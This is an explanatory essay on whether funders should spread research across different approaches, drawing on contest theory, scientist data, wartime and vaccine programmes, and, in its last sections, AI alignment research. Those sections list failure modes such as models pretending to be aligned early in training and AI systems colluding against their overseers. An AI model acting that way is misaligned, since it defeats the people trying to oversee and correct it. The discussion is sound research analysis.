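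A simpler scheme adds the same bonus to every reward. *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020) gives an example with one place that has a 0.1 chance of holding a reward of 5 and another that has a 0.2 chance of holding a reward of 1. Two searchers who share the first place expect 0.25 each, while either would expect only 0.2 alone at the second. With a bonus of 1 for any find, sharing the first place is worth 0.3 each and searching the second alone is worth 0.4, so they separate. The bonus works here because the reward at the crowded place is large but unlikely. If the crowded place were more than twice as likely as the other to hold a reward, an equal bonus would make the crowding worse.

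### Rights over an open problem

Hopenhayn and Squintani trace crowding to the lack of rights over research problems. Patents cover only solutions, so anyone can join a promising line of research and take a share of its value.

Suppose each of the two problems had an owner, who hired researchers at the going wage and kept the value of the solution. Each owner would hire until one more researcher added no more value than the wage. With 40 researchers available, the wage would settle at 0.625, and one owner would hire 30 researchers and the other 10, the same split the planner would choose. The funder wouldn't need to know what either problem was worth, because the owners would have an incentive to find out.

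Researchers would have good reason to object, because their expected income would fall from 2.08 each to 0.625, and the owners would keep 62.5 of the total benefit of 87.5. The funder would also have to define each problem before anyone knew what a solution looked like. If it defined a problem too broadly, one owner could block every rival approach.

An owner might also not work on the problem and refuse to let others try. Idleness alone doesn't prove abuse, since a planner sometimes leaves a good problem for later. But an owner who neither works on a problem nor accepts a fair price for access is probably protecting something else, such as an existing product. A right that expires unless the owner uses it would limit the damage.

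### Paying only for a success that nobody else achieved

Rivals choose approaches that are too similar because they earn something for successes that others would have achieved anyway. A funder can remove that income by paying a successful team only if no other team succeeds.

In a simple example, two searchers are looking for a prize of 100, which is in box A with probability 0.7 and in box B with probability 0.3. The planner would send one searcher to each box and be certain of finding the prize. The table shows the searchers' expected earnings.

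| Boxes opened | Expected income if they split the prize | Expected income if only a lone finder earns it | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open A | 35 and 35 | 0 and 0 | 0.7 |
| One opens A, the other B | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 1 |
| Both open B | 15 and 15 | 0 and 0 | 0.3 |

If the two searchers split the prize, both open A, because half of A is worth more than all of B. If a searcher earns the prize only by finding it alone, one who shares A can gain 30 by moving to B. Once one is at A and the other at B, neither gains by switching, so the planner's allocation is an equilibrium.

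As with the two rival teams earlier, this rule pays each searcher the prize multiplied by what he or she adds to the group's chance of success, so any move that raises a searcher's income also raises the group's chance. Nakajima proved that, with more searchers, every equilibrium in which they make definite choices is still an allocation the planner could have chosen, as long as there are at least as many boxes as searchers and every box might hold the prize.

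The searchers still have to settle who gets A. If they can't communicate, each might choose at random, opening A 70 per cent of the time, which gives them a 0.79 chance of finding the prize. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) proves that no other random rule does better if all the searchers share it. Harsher competition doesn't help. If the funder also fined each of them 50 when both found the prize, they would avoid A too often, and the chance would fall to 0.77. Collet and Korman also point out that the funder doesn't need to know how many searchers there are, as it generally would to rebalance rewards between lines.

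The rule also corrects excessive entry. In the earlier example of free entry, each team had a 0.2 chance of success and a cost of 2, and 49 teams entered when the planner wanted 11. If the prize of 100 were paid only when exactly one team succeeded, the eleventh team would expect to win 2.1. A twelfth would expect only 1.7, less than its cost, so entry would stop at 11.

But with 11 teams, when any team succeeds, there is about a three-quarters chance that at least one other does too, and then the funder pays nobody. Few teams could survive on these terms without other income, and few funders could defend such terms in public. If teams expect the funder to give in and pay, they will again crowd onto the same research paths.

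Collusion has the same effect. If two teams both succeed, they can agree that one will stay silent in exchange for half the prize. This turns the rule back into an equal split, and in the example both searchers return to box A. A funder might suspect collusion if similar teams almost never report the same success.

It is also hard for the funder to decide how long to wait for a second success and to tell whether a rival found the answer independently or copied it. A rival with nothing to lose could repeat a published result to cancel the payment. Sealed reports with a common deadline would prevent this, but would also stop teams from learning from each other. The rule is easiest to use inside one organisation, or with AI agents, where the funder can see who tried what and nobody's livelihood depends on the prize.

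### Contests designed for variety

*Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) looks for a contest that would make two identical teams choose different approaches. In its model, approaches lie on a line from 0 to 1, all cost the same, and nobody knows which point is ideal. The funder can compare the finished results but can't write a contract that depends on their quality.

For example, suppose the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. A result is worth 100 if it is exactly right, and 4 less for every tenth of the line between it and the ideal point. Each team's research costs 5.

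With a fixed prize for the better result, both teams choose the midpoint, because moving away from it only makes winning less likely. Letina and Schmutzler propose a bonus tournament instead. Once everyone has seen the results, each team asks for either a bonus, here 20, or nothing, and the funder chooses the result that is worth more after subtracting what the team asked for. A team can ask for the bonus and still win only if its result is at least 20 better than its rival's. If the teams are at 0.25 and 0.75, each leads by that much a quarter of the time. A team that moved closer to its rival could never lead by 20, so it would earn nothing.

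| Contest | Approaches chosen | Expected value of the better result | Expected payment | Left for the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize of 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Bonus of 20 or nothing | 0.25 and 0.75 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Auction in which teams name any price | 0.25 and 0.75 | 95 | 15 | 80 |

Their main result is that a bonus tournament is the best contest of this kind for the funder, and that it produces the planner's level of variety if research is expensive enough. When research is cheap, the funder prefers less variety than the planner. If research cost each team only 2, the best bonus would be about 4.5 and the teams would be about 0.11 apart. The better result would be worth 92 on average, of which the funder would pay out 4 and keep 88.

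To set the bonus, the funder needs to know how quickly value falls with distance from the ideal, but not where the ideal is. The contest can fail if teams can enter without doing the work. Letina and Schmutzler show that in this case a bonus tournament is still the best contest if research is cheap enough, but above a certain cost no contest produces any variety. Large extra costs for unusual approaches have the same effect. In either case the funder would see near-identical entries despite the bonus.

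### Recruiting people who already differ

Fixed prizes do better when the teams start out different. In *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers* (Protopappas and Rietzke, 2025), each team has a speciality and pays more to work further from it. If the specialities are far enough apart and neither team has an advantage, a fixed prize can lead the teams to make the planner's choices.

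The prize must not be too large, because a larger prize draws both teams closer to the middle. Suppose the line and values are the same, the teams' specialities are at 0.1 and 0.9, and moving a distance d from a speciality costs 80d². With a prize of 16, the teams choose 0.15 and 0.85, the positions the planner would choose. With a prize of 64, they choose 0.3 and 0.7. A funder who raises the prize to attract more effort may therefore lose some of the variety it gained by recruiting teams with different specialities.

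Letina and Schmutzler note that a fixed prize would produce some variety if the teams disagreed about which approach was promising. Similarly, in Acemoglu's model, diversity among researchers partly corrects the neglect of future technologies.

*Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) cites Jeppesen and Lakhani's study of 166 contests on InnoCentive, a website where organisations post technical problems. They found that the best ideas often came from women, many of whom were marginal in their professions, and from people with expertise in a different field from the problem. But these people chose which contests to enter, so the finding doesn't show that outsiders picked by a funder would do as well.

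To recruit for diversity, a funder needs to know how people differ but not which approach is right. When this fails, it is usually because the recruits differ in ways that don't affect the research. A team from five countries and three disciplines may still share one assumption, especially if all its members had to impress the same selection panel. The funder can check by asking recruits for their proposals before they meet. If the proposals are already alike, the recruitment hasn't made the research more diverse.

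### The case for doing nothing

All these remedies have costs, and the distortions they correct may be small. In the worked examples, rivals working on one problem had a 0.431 chance of success, compared with 0.452 under a planner, and crowding reduced the benefit by about 5 per cent. A scheme that spent a tenth of the budget on administration could easily do more harm than good.

Spreading out also sacrifices economies of scale. Suppose a funder has 20 to spend on two families of approaches, whose shared assumptions hold with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Each attempt costs 2 and works half the time if its family's assumption holds. Each family also needs its own equipment. If the equipment costs 6 per family, the funder can afford seven attempts in the better family, for a 0.50 chance of success, or two in each, for a 0.56 chance, so spreading out is better. If the equipment costs 8 per family,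 the funder can afford six attempts in the better family, for a 0.49 chance, or one in each, for a 0.40 chance, so concentrating is better.

Duplicated work also exposes mistakes, a benefit that most of the models leave out. Suppose an approach has a 0.2 chance of working. A team that tries it always reports success if it works, and reports success a tenth of the time if it doesn't. A single reported success is then genuine 71 per cent of the time. If a second team tries the same approach and also reports success, the figure rises to 96 per cent. If only one of the two teams reports success, that success must be a mistake, so a funder who pays only for unique successes would pay for the mistakes and not for the genuine successes. A funder who uses that rule should pay for replication separately.

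The strongest reason for a funder to show restraint is how little it knows. Bryan and Lemus conclude that correcting the direction of research requires knowledge of inventions that people could have made but didn't. Ordinary patents and prizes don't depend on such knowledge, and according to the version of Bryan and Lemus's abstract printed by Marginal Revolution (2017), these policies may do worse than no policy. Cheang and Pennington, in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, similarly argue that those who try to steer a whole economy's innovation overestimate what a central authority can know, though they don't conclude that governments should leave everything to the market.

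This argument is stronger against elaborate subsidies than against acting at all. A funder that can't support every applicant has to choose among them, and ranking proposals one by one also shapes the field, usually towards what most reviewers already believe. The funder can ask applicants what their approach assumes and check whether the funded projects all share the same assumption. This takes little effort and doesn't require the funder to know which approach will work.

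## What past programmes and data on scientists show

Whether a funder should act depends on how large the distortions are in practice, and worked examples can't show that. The evidence comes from past programmes that backed several approaches at once, and from data on what scientists choose to study and what they lose when a rival beats them to a result.

### The atomic bomb

Scherer recounts that in December 1941 gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge seemed the most promising of the five methods of making bomb material. Five months later, Conant judged all five about equally promising. In November 1942 the programme's leaders cancelled the centrifuge plant, so anyone who had backed only the two favourites of December 1941 would have lost one of them within a year. The other four methods continued into production, though the heavy-water work stayed small.

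The original estimate of about 100 million dollars per method was far too low. By the end of 1945 the gaseous diffusion plant had cost about 510 million dollars, the electromagnetic plant about 480 million and the plutonium works about 390 million. Under the simple stopping rule, if each approach has a 50 per cent chance of success, a fivefold increase in the cost per approach reduces the best number of approaches by two or three.

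The United States backed many methods of making the material for an atomic bomb. If it had backed only graphite reactors, which made plutonium, it might have had a bomb at about the same time and saved about a billion dollars. It tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, three weeks before it dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima.

The uranium plants provided insurance against problems with plutonium. In 1944 physicists found that the simplest bomb design, a gun that fires one piece of material into another, wouldn't work with plutonium from the reactors. The plutonium bomb then depended on implosion, a much harder design that nobody could be sure would work until the test in July 1945. The gun design did work with uranium, and its designers were confident enough to use it without a full test.

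Suppose implosion, the plutonium method, had an 80 per cent chance of success and the uranium plants were certain to work. Spending a billion dollars on those plants would then have been justified if a bomb was worth more than 5 billion. We can't determine from the history whether 80 per cent was the right figure, because implosion was tried once and worked.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme that began in May 2020, committed more than 10 billion dollars within a few months to six candidates, which used three technologies. Much of the money paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Pfizer accepted an advance order for doses but no money for development.

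| Technology | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| RNA | Moderna | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | US authorisation in February 2021 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca and Oxford | British authorisation in December 2020, none in the US |
| Protein | Novavax | US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | First version too weak in older people, European approval of a later version in November 2022 |

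Under the probabilities that Ahuja and colleagues used in August 2020, the mix of six candidates would have had a 74 per cent chance of at least one success if all six had reached phase 3. Six candidates of a single established type would have had a 57 per cent chance, and six RNA vaccines 43 per cent. Treating the actual six as independent would have given 84 per cent, which is ten percentage points too high.

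The same model rated RNA as less likely to work than either of the other two technologies. A funder who could afford only one technology would therefore not have chosen RNA, which turned out to be the quickest. Americans would have waited about 11 weeks longer for their first authorised vaccine if only the viral vector candidates had existed, and 19 months longer if only the protein candidates had. This is better evidence for parallel funding than the number of successes, because it shows that a sensible early ranking was wrong.

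The results are weaker evidence about how correlated the candidates were. Five of the six worked in their first version. The model gives a 2 per cent probability of at least five doing so, compared with 0.6 per cent if the candidates were independent and had the same individual odds. Both probabilities are so low that the individual odds were most likely too pessimistic.

Although the six candidates used several technologies, they all trained the immune system to recognise the same target, the virus's spike protein. That was a good choice, but when the Omicron variant arrived with a heavily altered spike, all of them protected less well against infection.

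### Why success stories are weak evidence

A successful parallel programme might have succeeded with fewer approaches. Suppose many funders each back five independent approaches, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. About 97 per cent of the funders succeed, but in 52 per cent of those successes the first approach alone would have been enough. With 11 approaches that each have a 20 per cent chance, the first alone would have been enough in 22 per cent of successes. We therefore can't tell from a programme's success how much the extra approaches added, because that depends on the chance each approach had at the start.

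Often nobody learns how the rejected alternative would have turned out. Scherer mentions that the United States built two full-scale prototypes as precursors to the F-22 and F-35 fighters, much as Nelson recommends in his example. The losing designs never went into production, so their final cost and performance remain unknown.

Historians and managers also prefer to tell stories about successes. The five companies that tested BACE1 drugs for Alzheimer's disease were running parallel paths too, and none succeeded, but people seldom cite such cases alongside the atomic bomb as examples of the strategy. Scherer thinks the famous cases are not atypical, but acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel paths.

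A fair test would compare similar problems on which funders backed different numbers of approaches, and it would include the programmes that failed.

### What multiple discoveries can prove

Merton's multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more scientists, look like direct evidence that scientists choose research projects that are too similar. He collected 264 of them, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had more.

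The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a thousand researchers each pick one of a thousand problems at random and solve it. On average, 368 problems get no researchers, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three, and 19 get more than three. Merton's counts fit this fairly well, except that he found more cases with many discoverers. The extra cases might come from researchers crowding onto popular problems, or from Merton noticing the most striking cases.

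Multiple discoveries don't prove that researchers are imitating each other, since random choice produces them too, and they don't prove that effort is being wasted. In the earlier example of two teams choosing projects on a line, when a planner chooses the projects, both teams succeed in 58 per cent of the cases where the problem is solved, compared with 83 per cent when the teams are rivals. A rate of 60 per cent might therefore look wasteful even though it is close to the best that two teams can do. Nobody has measured the planner's rate for a real field.

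Counts of multiples can also understate duplicated effort because, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, historians rarely record the teams that tried and failed. If two independent teams each have a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, both will succeed, producing a multiple, only 4 per cent of the time.

### What scientists lose when a rival is first

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the reward for being first in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public database, which usually keeps it hidden from other scientists for two to six months before releasing it. If one team's structure is released while a second team's structure of the same or a very similar protein is still hidden, the second team had finished its work without seeing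 the first team's result.

In 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University uploaded nearly identical structures of the same protein complex a week apart. Irvine's came out two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper, published in *Science*, received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's received 39 in a less prominent journal.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects. Teams from leading universities won slightly more often, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The losers' papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners', or 44 per cent of the citations to the pair. The losers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all and about 20 per cent less likely to publish in one of the top ten journals.

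Most of the citation gap came from differences in which journals published the papers. Between papers in the same journal, it was only 4 per cent. Papers released within a month of each other did about equally well, while a paper released eight months after its rival received about half as many citations, though this may be partly because teams that expected little credit took longer to publish.

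The races cover about 5 per cent of projects, but this isn't the rate of duplication in the field because it leaves out teams that learned of a rival's result before uploading their own. Hill and Stein found that many of these teams had already collected their data by then. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than the main group of losers, and often added more proteins or studied what the protein does. So part of the duplicated work turned into something different. Models that end with the first success leave this out.

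### Testing the winner-takes-all assumption

The loser still gets 44 per cent of the citations, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all. But this doesn't remove the bias towards similar approaches. In the earlier example, paying teams more when both succeeded made that bias stronger.

How much stronger depends on what the winner would have earned without a rival, which we can't learn from the data. The winner may lose nothing to the second paper. In that case, if a lone success earns 100, the winner of a double success gets 100 and the loser gets 79, so a team that doesn't know whether it will win can expect 89.5 on average. Alternatively, the two papers may split the attention one would have received, so the average is 50. Here is what each assumption gives in the earlier example.

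| Average payment when both teams succeed | Correlation between projects | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5 (measured gap, winner loses nothing) | 0.97 | 0.406 |
| 70.5 (gap that scientists expect, winner loses nothing) | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| 50 (the two papers divide one paper's credit) | 0.84 | 0.431 |
| Planner's choice | 0.59 | 0.452 |

The second row comes from a survey of 822 structural biologists, who expected a scooped paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the winning paper. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in the data. Correcting these fears, as Hill and Stein suggest, might reduce anxiety about competition, but in this example it would also make the teams' projects more alike. Fear also does harm that the example leaves out. In a companion study, Hill and Stein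 found that competition to publish first led scientists to rush and do worse work.

Scientists may also lose more from being scooped than citations to the one paper show. Over the next five years, scooped scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work, and scooped beginners 34 per cent fewer. Winning beginners averaged about 76 citations to that later work, so scooped beginners lost roughly 25, on top of about six on the scooped paper. The total, about 31, is slightly more than the 29 citations an average winning paper earned. By this rough calculation, winner-takes-all might fairly describe a beginner's rewards, even though it poorly describes the rewards for a single paper. The career losses were smaller and less certain over ten years.

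Reputation also affects how citations are divided. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. Averaged over wins and losses, the obscure laboratory's expected share is about 40 per cent and the well-known one's about 60. The model therefore implies that lesser-known laboratories have more reason to choose a different approach.

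All these figures come from a field with one right answer per protein. Hill and Stein think the penalty might be smaller in economics, where two papers on one question can differ a lot. But replication may earn more credit in an experimental field than in pure mathematics.

### Do scientists play it too safe?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied what scientists chose to research rather than how they were rewarded. They built a network from 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever the same article covered both. They classified each link as a repeat of a known link, a new link between known chemicals, or a link to a chemical not studied before.

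From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links between chemicals in published articles repeated known ones. Scientists' mix of research strategies hardly changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists were missing opportunities. That inference holds only if the number of worthwhile new links also grew, and most random pairs of chemicals have no interesting connection.

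In Foster and colleagues' data, articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. If 90 per cent of repeat projects lead to a publication, a project seeking a new link needs at least a 69 per cent chance of publication to average as many citations, and one seeking a new chemical needs at least a 58 per cent chance. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed so often, but they couldn't check because failed projects leave no article.

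If Foster and colleagues are right, citations reward caution, and scientists already take more risks than citations alone would justify. They attribute the extra risk-taking to the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did.

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, asked how much caution slows science down. They used more than two million papers and almost 300,000 patents, covering over 30,000 molecules, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*. They described scientists' strategy with five parameters, including how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. They measured a strategy's efficiency by the number of experiments it needs to uncover a given share of the network of linked molecules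 (Ball, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*).

They then simulated thousands of strategies on a supercomputer. The efficient ones involved more risk as a field matured, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), whereas real scientists became more cautious over time. Focusing on well-known molecules worked in new fields, where many experiments reveal something, but was wasteful in established ones.

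A calculation shows why duplication gets worse as a field ages. Suppose a field has 100 links to find and each experiment tests one of them. If nobody repeats an experiment, finding half the links takes 50 experiments and finding 90 per cent takes 90. If scientists choose at random without knowing what others have tried, finding half takes about 69 experiments and finding 90 per cent takes about 229. The extra experiments in this example are due entirely to missing information, which is why Rzhetsky and colleagues also recommend publishing failed experiments.

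Their measure of efficiency has two weaknesses. It gives every link the same value, so a study that explains how a known drug works gets no credit. The network to be uncovered contains only links that scientists eventually published, so the simulations can't show what a bolder strategy would have found outside it.

Researchers also disagree about why scientists are cautious. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, praised the analysis but said that scientists' caution might be a rational scientific choice rather than a response to incentives. The statistician John Ioannidis argued that synthesis and step-by-step progress can matter more than disruptive innovation, though he agreed that grant panels favour low-risk proposals.

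Limited information is another possible cause, since scientists can't use facts they never read about, whatever the rewards. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combine only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries, and do so faster when the facts are close together in the network of citations.

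Scientists can also be cautious without all working on similar things. If each worked cautiously on a different cluster of chemicals, the field would still be diverse. The preference for well-known molecules suggests crowding, but neither study measured what one more researcher would have added elsewhere.

### Herding in drug development

Drug developers seem to crowd even more. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) examined 356,403 clinical trials from four decades and found that more than 96 per cent tested drugs against proteins that earlier trials had targeted. The tested drugs target only 12 per cent of the proteins in the human interactome, the network of interacting proteins in the body. At the current rate, developers would need 170 years to target every protein that a drug could act on.

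The 96 per cent figure could arise even if no two companies ever chose the same target. A drug goes through several trials before approval, and developers then test it in other doses, combinations and diseases. If each new target led to just 24 further trials, 96 per cent of all trials would involve an old target. The 170 years would be a problem only if most of the neglected proteins were worth targeting.

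The distribution of drugs across targets is better evidence. The model of drug discovery in *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* could reproduce it only if developers preferred proteins that others had already targeted. In its simulations, developers tested only 21 new targets a year, while 175 drugs, 17 per cent of the total, targeted a single protein. The last of those 175 would add practically nothing if they all treated the same disease and only the best one mattered. But drugs aimed at one protein can treat different diseases or patients, and then their benefits add up.

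Developers could also prefer old targets because they have learned which targets are sound, as with the PD-1 and PD-L1 cancer drugs. A planner would want some developers to follow early successes. To identify herding, we would have to show that the latest drug for a popular protein adds less, for its cost, than a first drug for a neglected one, and we can't show that by counting trials.

### Which predictions have had a test

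The prediction with the best experimental support is that a group can find better solutions when its members know less about each other's work. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on complex statistical problems using different communication networks. Groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions, which agrees with Mandler's argument for isolated schools and with Nakajima's boxes. However, the participants adopted other solutions only when these were better, so they resembled researchers with a reliable test of success, which many fields lack.

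Structural biology has provided a good test of the assumption that the winner takes all the rewards. In that field, the assumption is wrong for individual papers and perhaps roughly right for some careers. The prediction that researchers crowd into popular lines of research has been only partly tested. Several studies have found the expected pattern, but a planner might also put many people on the best lines. Bryan and colleagues did compare research on Covid-19 drugs with what a planner would choose, but they had to use a model to estimate the planner's choice.

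No one has directly tested Dasgupta and Maskin's central claim that rivals choose more correlated approaches than a planner would. Arora and colleagues' data on drug projects come closest to a test, but firms with more projects may differ from the rest in other ways. The rules for how many approaches to fund are also untested, including the prediction that the best number rises and then falls as the odds get worse. Contests that pay teams to be different are still only proposals.

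The main obstacle is that failed projects leave few records. Hill and Stein could study scooped teams only because the protein database keeps finished structures that never reach a journal. Grant agencies could create a similar record by asking every applicant which approach they propose and how likely they think it is to work. The agencies could then track the projects that fail and, where possible, the ones the agencies reject.

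## Whether alignment approaches would fail together

Vaccine trials eventually showed which candidates worked, but alignment researchers have no comparable results because their methods are meant for systems more capable than today's. To judge whether the approaches would fail together, a funder has to look at what researchers are working on and the assumptions each approach depends on.

### What the field works on

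Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most detailed recent survey, sorting the field into dozens of agendas and estimating the full-time staff on most of them. Here are some of the largest and smallest agendas.

| Agenda | What researchers try to do | Rough full-time staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's outputs during and after training until it behaves well | More than 500 | Most of the AI industry |
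| Interpretability (14 entries) | Understand or change what happens inside a model | 400 to 900 | AI companies, Coefficient Giving, universities |
| Safeguards | Block or flag harmful behaviour by a model in use | More than 100 | Most big AI companies |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10 to 100 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | Prove that a system's outputs meet a formal safety standard | 10 to 100 | ARIA (a British government research agency), Coefficient Giving and others |
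| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1 to 10 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving and others |

These numbers are very rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry. The interpretability total adds up its separate estimates and counts some people more than once. For example, two of the fourteen entries name the same ten researchers. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reported invented titles in the entry on one company's work. But no plausible correction would close the gap between more than 500 people and fewer than ten.

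The map also goes out of date quickly. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, noted that the live agendas had changed completely in five years.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) acknowledged that money is harder to assign to agendas than staff, but we can see where the money comes from. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $570 million in donations for 2025, 72 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, part of which is for other catastrophic risks, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The totals include some double counting, and they cover policy work and training as well as research.

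The listed funders are less separate than they appear. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he contributed to a new fund called Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both rely on panels of outside evaluators, so no single group decides where all his money goes. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

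### What companies have reason to fund

AI companies have a reason to fund methods that also improve their products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to earn high ratings. As Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult people. A company would therefore pay for it even if it did not fear a catastrophe. Legal obligations under California's SB 53 or the European Union's code of practice also give companies a reason to assess risks.

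Companies have less reason to fund a method that would make their models weaker, slower to build or more expensive. Researchers call these drawbacks the safety tax. A company that accepts them may fall behind its rivals, while everyone shares the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe. Companies may also neglect theory that will matter only for later systems, much as the scientist in Acemoglu's model neglects technologies that are not yet in use.

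The funding largely fits this explanation. Arb Research lists ARIA and Coefficient Giving as funders of Guaranteed-Safe AI, Scientist AI and the learning-theoretic agenda, and lists no AI company as a funder of any of them. These agendas rest on different ideas, but all three would suffer if either funder lost interest in unconventional work.

There are exceptions. Google funds research on debate, a method that may be expensive to use. According to the UK government, OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers.

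Predictions about company incentives can also be wrong. In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams surveyed safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They expected the companies to have little reason to study safety by design, the safety of many interacting AI systems, or "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so researchers can study them. By 2025 Anthropic researchers were testing lie detectors on a collection of dishonest model organisms, though the other two subjects have stayed small.

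A company doesn't fully control its research portfolio. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai's paper, which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, asks whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Besides RLHF, it covers six techniques:

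- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human ratings with those of an AI model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, as Wen and colleagues' agents did.
- Debate trains models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. It relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood.
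- Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers. The helpers then learn to do the whole task, and the process starts again with a harder one.
- Scientist AI, as in the table above, would answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty without pursuing goals.

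Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that could affect many techniques at once:

- The safety tax is so high that developers don't use the technique.
- AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
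- Training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one.
- A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their verdicts, with "yes" where a technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
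|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

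RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses. RLHF shares all of them except collusion, because no second AI system takes part in the feedback. All three are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train models, and Dung and Mai think this fit also explains why they share so many weaknesses. Debate shares four of RLHF's five weaknesses, although it can expose a deceptive model.

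The other three techniques, Scientist AI, representation engineering and debate, share fewer weaknesses. Scientist AI's only definite weakness is its cost. It is the only technique that avoids bad generalisation, because it aims to remove the goals that could generalise badly. Representation engineering has two weaknesses and shares only one of them, bad generalisation, with debate. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on combining debate with current training methods and adding representation engineering. They think private companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI, so they suggest a publicly funded programme.

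### How far to trust the verdicts

Dung and Mai argued for these verdicts from published research. They did not run experiments, consult a panel of experts or estimate probabilities, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain.

Some of their verdicts differ between the table and the text. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they warn that the AI helpers may be prone to both. If the text is right, amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, and early deception threatens five of the seven techniques. They also treat very high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table.

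The number of weaknesses is a poor measure of a technique's reliability. The list leaves out problems specific to one technique, since these wouldn't make several fail together. Representation engineering, for example, might not work if dangerous behaviour has no stable pattern inside the model. That one problem could be more likely than several of the seven combined. Such a comparison also favours untested proposals. Researchers have used RLHF for years and seen it go wrong, while nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI.

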